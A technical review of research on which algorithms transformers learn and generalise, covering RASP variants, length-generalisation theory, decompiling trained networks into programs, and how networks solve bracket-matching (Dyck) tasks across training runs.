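RASP is too permissive to predict what a transformer will learn. In particular, it allows direct comparisons and arithmetic on position numbers that real transformers can't carry out (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, *Born a Transformer*, 2025). In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues therefore defined RASP-L, a restricted version meant to contain only what transformers learn easily. In RASP-L, as in most language models, no position can use information from later ones.

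"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" conjectures that a transformer will generalise to inputs longer than those it was trained on if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. Training on strings of up to 50 tokens can't distinguish between programs that differ only on longer strings. But if training tends to find a short program, and that program is correct at every length, the network should also work on longer strings.

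*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) summarises results in which transformers generalised to longer inputs when counting, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying strings without repeated tokens. They failed to generalise on addition, parity, and copying strings with repeated tokens, three tasks for which no RASP-L program was known.

The two copying tasks differ in whether they require the kind of position arithmetic that RASP-L leaves out. If no token repeats, the network can find where the current token occurred in the original and copy the token after it, without using position numbers. If the current token occurred more than once, the network has to keep track of how far along the string it is, which requires that arithmetic.

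Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to rewrite tasks on which the network had failed. In ordinary notation, a sum begins with its leading digit, which depends on carries from every digit to its right. They had the network write the units digit first, and they put matching markers next to digits that belong together so that it could find a digit's partner without computing a position. For parity, they had it write out intermediate results. Changes like these produced strong length generalisation on both addition and parity. This is better evidence for the conjecture than classifying earlier results, because the researchers used the conjecture to choose the changes.

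*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* applies the same idea to the architecture. Parity, addition and copying all have solutions that repeat one RASP-L step, with the number of repetitions depending on the input. Transformers that repeat the same layers, adapting the number of repetitions to the problem, generalised to longer inputs better than the baselines.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) disputes the inference that a transformer will learn a task easily because a short program solves it. The paper grants that a small transformer might find a short program by chance. But it argues that a large one with random initial weights should start out mixing many computations together chaotically, and that there is then no reason a short program would be easy to find.

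A more practical weakness of the conjecture is that it predicts failure when no short program is known, but researchers may not have thought of one yet. It also doesn't specify how short a program has to be.

### Counting programs and the idealised learner

C-RASP, or Counting RASP, is restricted enough that researchers can prove some tasks have no C-RASP program. Yang and Chiang introduced it in 2024, and *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls it the standard formalism for studying what decoder-only transformers can do.

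A C-RASP program assigns true or false to each position. It can check which symbol is at the position and combine statements with "and", "or" and "not". It can also count how many positions up to the current one satisfy a statement, written #[…], and compare weighted sums of such counts with a constant. The following program accepts strings that alternate between a and b, such as abab:

1. fine := (#[a] − #[b] = 0) or (#[a] − #[b] = 1)
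2. always := (#[not fine] = 0)
3. accept := always and (#[a] = #[b])

On abab, the number of a's minus the number of b's is 1, 0, 1, 0 at successive positions, and the program accepts the string. On abba, the difference is 1, 0, −1, 0. The program rejects this string because the difference is negative at the third position, even though the totals are equal at the end.

Parity has no C-RASP program. Roughly, a fixed program can compare a count with only a fixed set of thresholds, but parity changes each time the count rises by one, however high it gets. An extended version, C-RASP[pos], adds a few operations on positions, such as finding the position just before the current one. It has a program for copying strings with no repeated tokens, but not for copying strings that have them.

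Huang, Yang and colleagues used this language to prove a version of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), for an idealised learner instead of gradient descent. The learner receives correct answers for all strings up to some length and picks a transformer that fits them while keeping a measure of the network's complexity low. It repeats this for longer and longer strings, producing a sequence of transformers. If the task has a C-RASP[pos] program, this sequence settles on a single algorithm, and from some point on the chosen transformers are also correct on strings longer than those they were fitted to. To prove this, Huang, Yang and colleagues define "limit transformers", idealised networks that represent what such a sequence converges to.

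The theory guarantees length generalisation only for tasks that have a program. The claim that transformers fail when there is no program rests on experiments, as Veitsman and colleagues note. Those experiments trained small GPT-2-style transformers on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of 51 to 150. The tasks included majority, sorting, copying and parity, as well as 17 simple formal languages. Length generalisation correlated closely with the existence of a program.

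One result in a later run of the same battery seems to conflict with C-RASP's predictions. The language {0,1,2}\*02\* contains the strings whose last symbol other than 2 is 0. C-RASP can't express it, yet a one-layer transformer scored 100% on strings of 101 to 150 symbols. The researchers suspect that their randomly drawn test strings were too easy, since other work has found that transformers make errors on harder ones.

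All of these predictions are about generalisation, so they would still be correct if a network copied 150-token strings using an algorithm nobody had imagined. The reasoning behind the conjecture is that the network has learned the short program, but correct answers on long strings are only indirect evidence of this.

### Copying and retrieval in pretrained models

Both the theorem and the battery concern transformers that learn one task from scratch. Veitsman and colleagues asked whether the same limits apply to large language models, which are trained on billions of tokens of varied text. They used copying and retrieval tasks. In retrieval, the model receives a string and a query token, and must return the token just before or after the query token in the string.

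They first proved what the theory predicts for transformers trained from scratch. Retrieval should generalise if the query occurs once. If it occurs several times, retrieving the neighbour of the first occurrence should generalise, but retrieving the neighbour of the last should not. Direction should never matter, so returning the token before the query should be as easy as returning the one after it, and copying backwards as easy as copying forwards.

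The symmetry is based on the induction head, a circuit that earlier researchers had found in language models. One attention head records, at each position, the token that came just before. A head in a later layer then finds the position whose recorded token matches the current one and copies the token at that position. After "23 6 9 … 23", this gives 6. Veitsman and colleagues argued that a mirror-image circuit, which they called an anti-induction head, should also exist. After "23 6 9 … 6", it would find the earlier 6 and copy the token recorded there, giving 23.

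They gave the tasks to Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion, using a few worked examples in the prompt and strings of 10 to 50 tokens. The results did not follow the predictions:

- Every model did better at retrieving to the right than to the left, and better at copying forwards than backwards.
- Copying strings with repeated tokens was nearly perfect, although C-RASP[pos] has no program for it.
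- Retrieving the neighbour of the first of several occurrences went badly, although a program for it exists.

I don't think this is a refutation. The models had been pretrained on strings far longer than 50 tokens, so these prompts tested which abilities pretraining had strengthened rather than whether the models could exceed their training lengths. When Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned models on the tasks directly, the difference between left and right disappeared wherever the theory guarantees length generalisation, but the models still had trouble with the tasks that lack a guarantee. They also traced the asymmetry to the pretrained models' circuits, where induction was stronger than anti-induction. That would make sense if continuing a repeated phrase helps predict ordinary text more often than working backwards from it does.

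The predicted weakness in copying reappeared in longer texts. Veitsman and colleagues asked models to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens made from randomised Lorem Ipsum, a mock Latin filler text, so that meaning couldn't help. They kept only outputs of roughly the right length and located the points where copying went from correct to incorrect. Most of these points were at ambiguous tokens, which are followed by different tokens at different places in the paragraph. An induction head alone can't determine which continuation to copy. The same models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly. This is the closest test of the mechanism because it checks a prediction about where in a text an error will begin, and a network that tracked its position wouldn't be expected to fail at those points.

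### Turning a trained transformer back into a program

Testing the claim that a transformer has learned a short program requires examining its weights. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), three of whom had also worked on the theorem, developed a way to do this in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. Earlier attempts to extract RASP programs mostly used specially designed transformer variants or transformers produced by the Tracr compiler. This study used small, ordinary transformers trained in the usual way.

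Their target language is D-RASP, short for Decompiled RASP. Its `select` operation uses a matrix to give every pair of positions a score, rather than a yes or no. The `aggregate` operation converts these scores into shares that sum to one, as attention does, and a final operation, `project`, turns a variable into scores for the next token. All of a program's variables derive from two starting ones, which record the token and the position.

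The translation follows every path that information can take through the network. In a transformer with one layer and one head, the vector at each position is the sum of a token part and a position part. An attention score multiplies two such vectors, so it splits into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one `select` line. The head's output splits into an average of tokens and an average of positions, which gives two `aggregate` lines. The program also has one line for the MLP, five `project` lines and a final sum, for a total of 13 lines.

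In a second layer, all of these variables can interact again, so the program grows quickly as layers are added. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, a network with one layer and four heads translates into 56 lines, while one with four layers and four heads translates into 16,201,616 lines.

The translation is exact only if layer normalisation can be replaced by a linear operation. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by its standard deviation, and the division is not linear. Huang and colleagues replace the standard deviation with a constant:

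(x − mean(x)) / σ(x) · γ + β → (x − mean(x)) · γ′ + β

If this hardly changes the network's answers, the network satisfies the linear layer-norm assumption. Other researchers had fine-tuned large language models to satisfy it with little loss of performance. But a parity network that relied on layer normalisation to amplify the effect of single digits, as Hahn and Rofin's analysis allows, would fail the test even if its algorithm were orderly.

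Simplification starts with pruning. Each connection gets a gate, and an optimiser adjusts all of the gates together to minimise

(difference from the original network's output distribution) + λ · (number of connections kept)

A higher λ gives a shorter program. A learned constant replaces each removed connection, so the parts downstream still receive a plausible input. Pruning starts with whole components, then moves to individual paths and finally to the separate terms of the attention scores, so that all 16 million lines never have to be written out. Huang and colleagues then try to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with standard operations from a library, such as "the key equals the query". Where none fits, they interpret the matrix or MLP by inspecting its inputs and outputs.

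They measure success by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program makes the same prediction as the original network at every position that counted in training. The program therefore has to reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers. They count a network as decompiled if some program matches it on at least 90% of inputs of up to 150 tokens, and they keep the shortest such program. They chose the 90% threshold by common sense.

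### Which networks could be decompiled

The networks trained on strings of up to 50 tokens, as in the original battery. The table gives the accuracy on strings of 101 to 150 tokens for the best network on each algorithmic task:

| Task | Accuracy at 101–150 | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Find the most frequent symbol | 99.7% | yes |
| Find the majority of a string of bits | 100.0% | yes |
| Three majority problems, interleaved | 97.9% | yes |
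| Sort a list | 100.0% | yes |
| Count from one number to another | 99.3% | yes |
| Copy, no repeated tokens | 99.1% | yes |
| Copy backwards, no repeated tokens | 99.6% | yes |
| Copy, no repeated pairs of tokens | 99.8% | yes |
| Copy with repeats | 0.0% | no |
| Parity | 63.2% | no |
| Binary addition | 0.0% | no |

The pattern also held between networks trained on the same task. A network with four layers and four heads copied strings perfectly at the training lengths but scored 0% on the longest ones, and Huang and colleagues couldn't decompile it.

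Results on the 17 formal languages were more mixed. Networks generalised on 14, and Huang and colleagues could decompile 9 of those. They could not decompile any of the three networks that failed to generalise. One of the five generalising networks they couldn't decompile was trained on {0,1,2}\*02\*. They see that failure as consistent with theory because C-RASP can't express the language. The same explanation doesn't work for nested brackets. Decompilation failed for brackets nested up to three levels deep but worked for two, four and twelve levels, even though a short counting program exists for all four depths. A failure to decompile therefore doesn't show that no short program exists.

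Some extracted programs are very simple. Despite the difference between 56 lines and 16 million, both networks for the most frequent symbol reduced to the same three-line program, which averages the tokens seen so far, uses the resulting shares as scores, and picks the highest. To sort 10, 15, 4, 9, the network attends at each step to numbers larger than the last one it wrote, giving most weight to the smallest of them. After writing 4, it attends mainly to 9, and an MLP turns the weighted average into a definite choice. For counting, a single matrix maps each number to the next, and attention handles the start and the end.

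Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks with different seeds for each of the eight tasks on which networks had generalised. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalised and 56 could be decompiled, but the two sets differed. All ten networks for copying without repeated pairs generalised, but only seven could be decompiled. For the interleaved majority problems, two could be decompiled although none of the ten generalised. Only one of the ten counting networks generalised, so an architecture that can learn a task with a short program may still fail to learn it in most training runs.

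Huang and colleagues tested whether the failures occurred only because the program had to reproduce erratic answers on long strings. They took six networks that were nearly perfect at the training lengths and poor beyond them, and required a match only on strings of up to 50 tokens. They could then decompile three of the six, but not the other three. Some networks evidently get nearly perfect answers by a method that doesn't reduce to a short program.

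### Were the programs named in advance?

Some of the extracted programs had been predicted earlier. In 2021, *Thinking Like Transformers* proposed finding a majority from a histogram, the share of each symbol. Zhou and colleagues had proposed the copying program, and the extracted one matches it operation by operation. One step records the previous token at each position, and the next finds the match and copies. The extracted program for copying backwards uses the anti-induction head that Veitsman and colleagues had derived by symmetry.

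The copying program is a weaker advance prediction than it appears from the dates, because researchers had found induction heads by reverse engineering language models before Zhou and colleagues wrote the program. The anti-induction head is a stronger prediction, because its proponents inferred it from a circuit for a different task, and a network trained from scratch turned out to use it.

Researchers discovered other programs only through decompilation. For copying strings without repeated pairs, Huang and colleagues extracted two different programs from different networks. One uses an MLP to build a table of three-token sequences, and the other uses only attention. Huang and colleagues call it intriguing that two of the bracket networks gave unequal attention to opening and closing brackets. Nobody published a list of expected programs with a threshold for how closely each should match,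 so researchers judged the resemblance afterwards, even for programs named in advance.

The short programs may also partly reflect the search method rather than the original networks. The translation turns every transformer that satisfies the layer-norm assumption into a D-RASP program, so only the program's length is informative. But the method favours short programs, keeps the shortest one that passes, and gives the optimiser a library of operations that people designed to be easy to understand. It also trains new constants and refits some MLPs, so the final program isn't just the original network with parts removed. The method shows that the remaining parts are sufficient, but the removed parts may have done the same job in parallel.

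However, the same search usually failed on networks of similar size that didn't generalise, so it can't find a short program for every network. The library supplied only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLPs. Repeated runs with different values of λ also mostly agreed. For 17 of 21 networks, every successful run kept a set of connections that contained the published set or was contained in it.

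I find the contrast between networks convincing, but Huang and colleagues interpret failures in a way that makes their hypothesis hard to refute. When they fail to decompile a network that doesn't generalise, they treat this as a finding about the network, not a shortcoming of the method. Only a network that generalises but can't be decompiled could count against them, and for the five languages where this happened they can attribute the failure to layer normalisation. A sharper test would fix the expected program for each task beforehand and count how many seeds produce it. The networks for the most frequent symbol would have passed, since all ten gave the same program, but the nine decompiled networks for copying backwards gave four different ones.

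### How long the training strings must be

The theorem about the idealised learner shows that it succeeds once the training strings are long enough, but gives no bound on that length, which could be 50 or 50 million. Chen, Ma and Li proposed in 2025 that a useful theory should give a length N, computable in advance from the size of the program, such that examples up to length N determine the answer at every length. They found such bounds for C-RASP programs with one layer and for some with two.

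Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no such bound exists for C-RASP in general, even with two layers. The proof goes as follows:

1. If one could compute N, one could decide whether two programs always agree, by comparing them on every string up to length N.
2. One could then also decide whether a program accepts any string at all, by comparing it with a program that rejects everything.
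3. For any polynomial equation in whole numbers, one can write a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the numbers of its different symbols solve the equation.
4. Deciding whether such a program accepts anything would therefore decide whether the equation has a solution. This is Hilbert's tenth problem, and Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can solve it.

C-RASP can only add and compare, so the difficult part is getting it to multiply. Yang and colleagues use strings of the form xⁿ(zⁿ y Zⁿ Y)ᵐ, where capital and lowercase letters are different symbols. For n = 2 and m = 3, this is xx followed by three copies of zzyZZY. The string has two x's, three y's and six z's, so the number of z's is the number of x's times the number of y's. C-RASP can check that a string has this form because y and Y must alternate, as a and b did above, and because every block must add as many z's as there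 are x's.

The result means that the training length needed to guarantee success on every program of a given size grows faster than any computable function of that size. This holds even for a learner that sees every example up to that length and fits them all perfectly, so better optimisation can't help. But the result concerns the worst program of each size and doesn't rule out guarantees for easier tasks. For majority, a one-layer learner needs strings only up to a length that grows with the square of the largest constant in the program. The result is also consistent with the theorem of Huang, Yang and colleagues, because the idealised learner still succeeds eventually, although nobody can compute in general when it will.

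A length bound can be computed if the language is restricted further. The uncomputability result assumes that a transformer rounds its numbers everywhere except inside attention, which lets a head spread its attention over arbitrarily many positions. If it also rounds inside attention, it can only count up to a threshold. Yang and colleagues show that such transformers correspond to a fragment called C-RASP₊, in which the weights on counts can't be negative. A program in this fragment can check that there are at least 1,000 a's, but not that there are more a's than b's. The length bound for the fragment is exponential in the program's size, and some programs need strings that long. For example, writing the program #[a] = n takes only about log n digits for the number n, but the only string of a's that satisfies it has length n.

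A bound on length still allows a huge number of strings. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of examples needed for C-RASP₊, and for one-layer C-RASP, from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the program. They showed that if two programs disagree on any string, they disagree on a highly repetitive one with a short description, such as "a, repeated a million times". A learner therefore needs only the strings with short descriptions, which are far fewer.

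Zetzsche and colleagues use their bound on the number of examples to explain an apparent counterexample to the theory. Bounded parity is the task of recognising strings that contain an even number of a's, and at most 2k of them. For any k, it has a C-RASP program that lists the possibilities #[a] = 0, #[a] = 2, and so on up to #[a] = 2k. The theorem therefore guarantees that transformers eventually succeed, but in experiments they fail to generalise even for moderate values such as k = 50. Zetzsche and colleagues point out that the list grows in proportion to k, so their bound is exponential in k. A program that checks for more than k a's only needs to contain the number k, which takes about log k digits, so its bound is polynomial in k. In their experiments, networks generalised almost perfectly on this second task and failed on bounded parity.

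This explanation is a retrodiction, since the failures on bounded parity were already known. It also relies on an upper bound on the number of examples needed, which can't prove that fewer would fail. Still, it gives program length a definite role again. Zhou and colleagues' conjecture was about short programs, whereas the C-RASP theorem considered only whether a program existed, which doesn't explain the failures on bounded parity.

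## Bracket languages and their many learned solutions

Bracket matching is good for studying how much the learned mechanism can vary between networks that solve the same task. It is simple enough that theorists can derive a condition that every correct network of a certain design must meet, and very different networks meet it.

### Dyck languages

The Dyck language with k types of bracket, Dyck_k, contains the strings in which every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type and no two pairs cross. With round and square brackets, `[()]` and `()[]` are in the language, but `([)]` is not. The depth at any position is the number of brackets still open:

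depth = (opening brackets so far) − (closing brackets so far)

Keeping track of the depth is enough with one type of bracket, but not with two. After `([` the next closing bracket must be `]`, and after `[(` it must be `)`, although the depth is 2 in both cases. The usual solution is a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at one end. Each opening bracket goes on top of the stack, and each closing bracket must match the top item and removes it.

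Dyck_{k,D} is the same language with depth limited to D, so `(([]))` is allowed if D is 3 but not if D is 2. The limit makes the number of possible stacks finite. With two bracket types and a depth of up to four, there are 31, including the empty one. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) argue that the bounded version is closer to human language, where clauses rarely nest inside the middle of other clauses more than three deep. The bounded version is also not covered by Hahn's 2020 proof that transformers whose heads each attend to a single position can't recognise even Dyck_1 at every length.

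### Looking up the last open bracket

Yao and colleagues gave explicit weights for a two-layer transformer that generates Dyck_{k,D}. In the first layer, a head attends equally to every position so far and averages their values, +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. This average equals the depth divided by the position number. The MLP and layer normalisation then turn the average into a point d on a circle, at an angle that depends only on the depth.

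In the second layer, the attention score that position i gives to position j is

score(i, j) = 20D² (d_i · d_j) + j/n + 2o_j

where n is the length of the input and o_j is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The product d_i · d_j is 1 if the depths are equal and smaller by more than 1/(10D²) if they aren't, so a difference in depth costs more than two points. An opening bracket earns two points, and the term j/n breaks ties in favour of the most recent. The head therefore picks the latest opening bracket at the current depth, which is always the top of the stack. On the prefix `[([])`, it does the following:

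| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[` | `(` | `[` | `]` | `)` |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Attends to position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Closing bracket allowed next | `]` | `)` | `]` | `)` | `]` |

This construction led people to expect a stack-like attention pattern, in which the second layer attends sharply to the last unmatched opening bracket. This was a retrodiction, because *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) had already reported the pattern in trained two-layer transformers. Yao and colleagues offered their construction as an explanation of it.

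Earlier experiments by Ebrahimi and colleagues showed that a network could fit its training data without stack-like attention, although networks with such attention generalised better to longer strings. They trained networks on strings of up to 50 brackets, some with a special symbol at the start of each string and some without. They counted a network's attention as compatible with a stack if, for each closing bracket they checked, at least one head attended most to the correct opening bracket. With the start symbol, compatibility was perfect at the training lengths. Without it, compatibility on Dyck_2 was almost zero, even at lengths where the network's answers were close to perfect. On strings of 76 to 100 brackets, the networks without stack-like attention got 14.5% right, compared with 93.3% for the others.

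Yao and colleagues also described a second algorithm, for a network with D+1 layers. Each layer matches and cancels the innermost unmatched brackets, which exposes the next pair out. Their experiments showed that two-layer transformers with a suitable position encoding can learn bounded Dyck languages and generalise to strings twice as long as the longest training strings. The experiments measured accuracy on closing brackets but did not examine the mechanism.

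### The balance condition

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked what all the two-layer solutions have in common. Myopic methods examine one component at a time, such as one head's attention pattern or one weight matrix. The researchers assumed that the first layer produces a vector that depends only on each bracket's type and depth, and worked out what the second layer must do to predict optimally on inputs of every length.

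The argument resembles the pumping lemma, a standard tool for proving that simple machines can't recognise certain languages:

1. Take a prefix that ends in a closing bracket and still has at least one bracket open. The type of the last open bracket determines which closing bracket may come next.
2. Insert a matched pair, such as `()`, many times over. The correct prediction stays the same.
3. The second layer adds up one weighted vector for each bracket. If the two vectors for a matched pair don't sum to zero, each copy leaves a remainder, and the remainders pile up.
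4. Layer normalisation rescales the total to a standard size. With enough copies, the remainders drown out everything else, and the network can no longer tell which bracket is open.

Matched pairs must therefore cancel exactly. A bracket's contribution is its value vector, the content that the head copies from it, multiplied by the exponential of its attention score. For a pair to cancel whichever closing bracket q is attending, the scores must satisfy

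score(q, opening) − score(q, closing) = c

where c can differ between kinds of pair but must be the same for every q. This is the balance condition. Wen and colleagues prove that it is necessary as long as every bracket contributes something to the sum. With suitable value vectors and a six-layer MLP after the attention, it is also sufficient. In the standard GPT design, which applies layer normalisation at a different point, a similar condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

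Perfect prediction at every length is an idealisation, so they also proved an approximate version. If a network's loss on strings of length N is close enough to optimal, the remainder from a matched pair, relative to the signal the network needs, is at most a constant divided by N.

### Why so many attention patterns are balanced

The balance condition relates the scores within each matched pair but doesn't determine which pairs receive the most attention. With two bracket types and a maximum depth of four, there are eight kinds of matched pair and six kinds of closing bracket that can attend while something is still open. That makes 96 attention scores. The condition imposes 40 equations on them, so 56 free parameters remain if each kind of bracket has its own independent vector.

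One choice is to make all the scores equal, so that the head attends to everything uniformly. Each bracket type at each depth can then have its own direction, with an opening bracket adding a vector in that direction and its partner subtracting it. On `[([])`, the round pair at depth 2 cancels and so does the square pair at depth 3. This leaves the vector for a square bracket at depth 1, which the MLP can use to determine that the next closing bracket must be `]`. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can do this for strings of any length, given a start symbol. When they fixed the attention to be uniform and trained the remaining weights, the networks reached over 99% accuracy.

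Cancelling pairs is a different algorithm from looking up the top of the stack, because it leaves the whole stack in the sum instead of retrieving one bracket. A prediction of focused attention based on the lookup construction would therefore be wrong for a network that cancels pairs. The balance condition may also explain why the two decompiled bracket networks gave opening and closing brackets unequal attention, since value vectors of different sizes can compensate for the difference.

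### What a single weight matrix can reveal

In a separate argument, Wen and colleagues consider pruning a transformer with random weights, which means setting some of the weights to zero and leaving the others as they are. They prove that if the random transformer is sufficiently wide and has four times as many layers as some target transformer, then with high probability it can be pruned to closely approximate the target.

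The target needs only some of those layers, and the others, at any depth, can pass their input along. So for any weight matrix in the random network, there are two prunings that compute different functions but leave that matrix with identical entries. Someone who looked only at that matrix could not tell which function the network computes.

This shows that such networks exist, but not that training produces them. Gradient descent doesn't prune random weights, and the proof uses a modified form of layer normalisation that pruning can switch off. The result also gives no reason to doubt an analysis that follows information through all the layers. Wen and colleagues object to inferring an algorithm from one part of a network, but they write that it is "still possible to develop circuit-level understanding about a particular model".

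They give an example of how that can go wrong. They trained a one-layer transformer to copy bracket strings, and its attention seemed to focus on closing brackets. This pattern looks meaningful but doesn't help with copying, because each position's residual stream already contains the symbol to copy.

### What trained networks did across seeds

Wen and colleagues tested whether training favours the stack-like pattern even if many others would work. They trained small transformers with two layers and one head on Dyck_{2,4} strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All of the models predicted the final closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy, but most did not have stack-like attention. Their attention patterns changed with the learning rate, the position encoding and the seed.

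They measured the variation by summing the squared differences between the attention weights of two networks that differed only in their seed, on the same input. Over 40 seeds, the average for the second layer was 2.20 with a position encoding and 2.27 without one, compared with 2.85 for completely random attention patterns. When they supplied the first layer's output by hand, as exact codes for type and depth, the average fell to 0.24. Most of the variation disappeared when the networks didn't have to learn their own first layer, even though the balance condition allows just as many patterns in that case.

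Further experiments with a slightly different architecture suggest that the networks shared part of the solution. Variation in the first layer was between 0.05 and 0.23, against a random baseline of 3.33, while variation in the second layer of two-layer networks was 7 or more. Variation can exceed the baseline when each network attends sharply but to different places. In the three-layer networks, attention in the first layer was close to uniform. Yao and colleagues' construction also uses uniform attention in the first layer, to count depth, so that half of the construction may have correctly predicted what the networks learned, though uniform attention alone doesn't prove that the layer was counting.

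### Penalising imbalance

The balance condition also implies that networks whose matched pairs fail to cancel should make errors on long strings. Wen and colleagues tested networks on prefixes of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Networks trained in the ordinary way were far from balanced, and those with a larger imbalance tended to be less accurate.

They then added a penalty to the training loss that measures how much the network's outputs on a string change when a block of nested, fully matched brackets is put in front of it. If the network cancels matched pairs, its outputs should not change. Training with this penalty reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy on long strings.

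The evidence that balance itself caused the improvement is weaker. In a second set of experiments, Wen and colleagues trained networks on prefixes of Dyck strings instead of complete strings. The penalty again reduced imbalance and improved length generalisation, but a network's imbalance no longer predicted how well it would generalise. The penalty directly trains the network to ignore irrelevant brackets, which could help in ways the measure of imbalance doesn't capture.

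### Training data that fits two rules

The networks described so far were all learning the same rule, whatever method they used to compute it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks on data that fit more than one rule. The networks had to accept or reject strings of round brackets. In the training data, every string to accept was properly nested, and every string to reject had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two totals.

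The two rules disagree about `())()(`:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `)` | `(` |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The string has three brackets of each kind, so the equal-count rule accepts it. The nesting rule rejects it because the third bracket has no open bracket to close, which takes the depth below zero. Li and colleagues tested every network on 1,000 unfamiliar strings with equal counts but improper nesting. A network should reject all of these strings if it checks nesting and none if it only counts.

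They trained 270 transformers with one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and three settings of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. For each combination, they used five sets of initial weights and three orderings of the data. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but on unfamiliar ones the networks formed three clusters. One followed the equal-count rule, and another mostly followed the nesting rule.

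The 12 networks in the third cluster accepted an unfamiliar string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. They can't have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it would accept about half of those they should reject. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the networks learned to override it on familiar strings but nothing in the data required them to do so elsewhere. Two findings support this. Many of the one-layer networks that ended up counting seem to have used the same rule earlier in training, and the rule survived only in one-layer networks trained without weight decay.

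Depth had a large effect on which rule the networks learned. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule, while two-layer networks usually came close to it and three-layer networks varied widely. Of the 66 networks that followed the equal-count rule perfectly, 61 had one layer, none had two and five had three. The nesting rule was harder to learn completely. Only 28 networks rejected at least 90% of the unfamiliar strings, and only three rejected them all.

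Weight decay made networks with the same architecture behave more alike, but the rule it favoured depended on depth. It pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting and two-layer networks towards nesting. This makes it hard to predict the outcome from the idea that regularisation favours the simplest rule, because which rule is simplest seems to depend on the number of layers. The number of heads made no significant difference, but the share of unfamiliar strings a network rejected could change by more than 90 percentage points when only the initial weights, or only the order of the data, changed.

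Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the same data. Each rejected more than 60% of the unfamiliar strings, and none learned the equal-count rule. LSTMs can count, so knowing what the architecture can compute would not have been enough to predict this.

### Forecasting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues then asked whether the way a network processed familiar strings could show which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones. This tests whether we can learn anything new about a network's behaviour by interpreting its internals, but it is not an advance prediction because it requires a trained network.

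They looked at attention from the end of the string, where the network gives its answer. They called a head hierarchical if its attention separated positions with negative depth from the rest on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position. Some of these heads always favour negative depths, so on `())()(` they would attend most to positions 3 and 5. Others, which Li and colleagues call sign-matching heads, favour positions whose depth has the same sign as the final depth, with zero counting as non-negative. On this string they would attend most to positions 1, 2, 4 and 6.

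Networks with a hierarchical head on familiar strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. The number of layers affected both, but it doesn't fully explain the link. In all five combinations of depth and weight decay where deeper networks had mixed outcomes, the median network without such a head rejected no more strings than the bottom quarter of networks with one. The forecast applies to groups of networks, and an individual network without a hierarchical head can still follow the nesting rule.

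To test whether the heads carry out the nesting check, Li and colleagues replaced all attention with uniform attention. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5 percentage points on average, but it often had a large effect on unfamiliar strings, and the direction of that effect depended on the type of head. Networks whose heads favoured negative depths on the unfamiliar strings became worse at rejecting them, as expected if the heads carry out the check. Networks with sign-matching heads became better at rejecting them, so their attention had been hindering the nesting check, even though the presence of these heads predicted that a network would use it.

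The heads don't always keep their roles. A quarter of those that matched signs on familiar strings favoured negative depths on unfamiliar ones. The improvement after ablation appeared only when Li and colleagues classified heads by what they did on unfamiliar strings. When they classified them by what they did on familiar strings, as the forecast requires, removing the attention tended to make both groups worse. The ablation flattened every head at once, although removing one head at a time had similar but smaller effects.

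Li and colleagues think sign-matching heads may be a by-product of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar data. Either way, the attention pattern was a useful indicator that the network had learned the rule, but it did not reliably show how the network carried it out.

### What networks from different seeds share

Architecture and data thus leave much of the learned mechanism undecided, a problem known as underdetermination. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, proposes looking for what stays the same across training runs. His method searches a network's activations for a small set of directions that vary strongly between inputs and strongly affect the output. These directions form an "algorithmic core" if the network still performs the task when only they remain, and drops to about chance when they are removed.

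Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers with different seeds to predict a four-state Markov chain, a random process that moves between visible states with fixed probabilities. Their weights had almost nothing in common, but in each network he found a core of three dimensions out of 64. The cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions but held almost the same information, with a correlation of about 0.99 after alignment. He also fitted a linear rule for how the core changes from one step to the next, and the rule's characteristic rates closely matched those of the Markov chain.

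These invariants may reflect the task more than the algorithm. Four distinct states span at most three dimensions, so one could predict the size of the core from the chain alone. Any network that represents the current state in those three dimensions, with none of the four states redundant, would also reproduce the chain's rates. Schiffman found that every run trained on modular addition learned rotations, but the rotations differed between runs.

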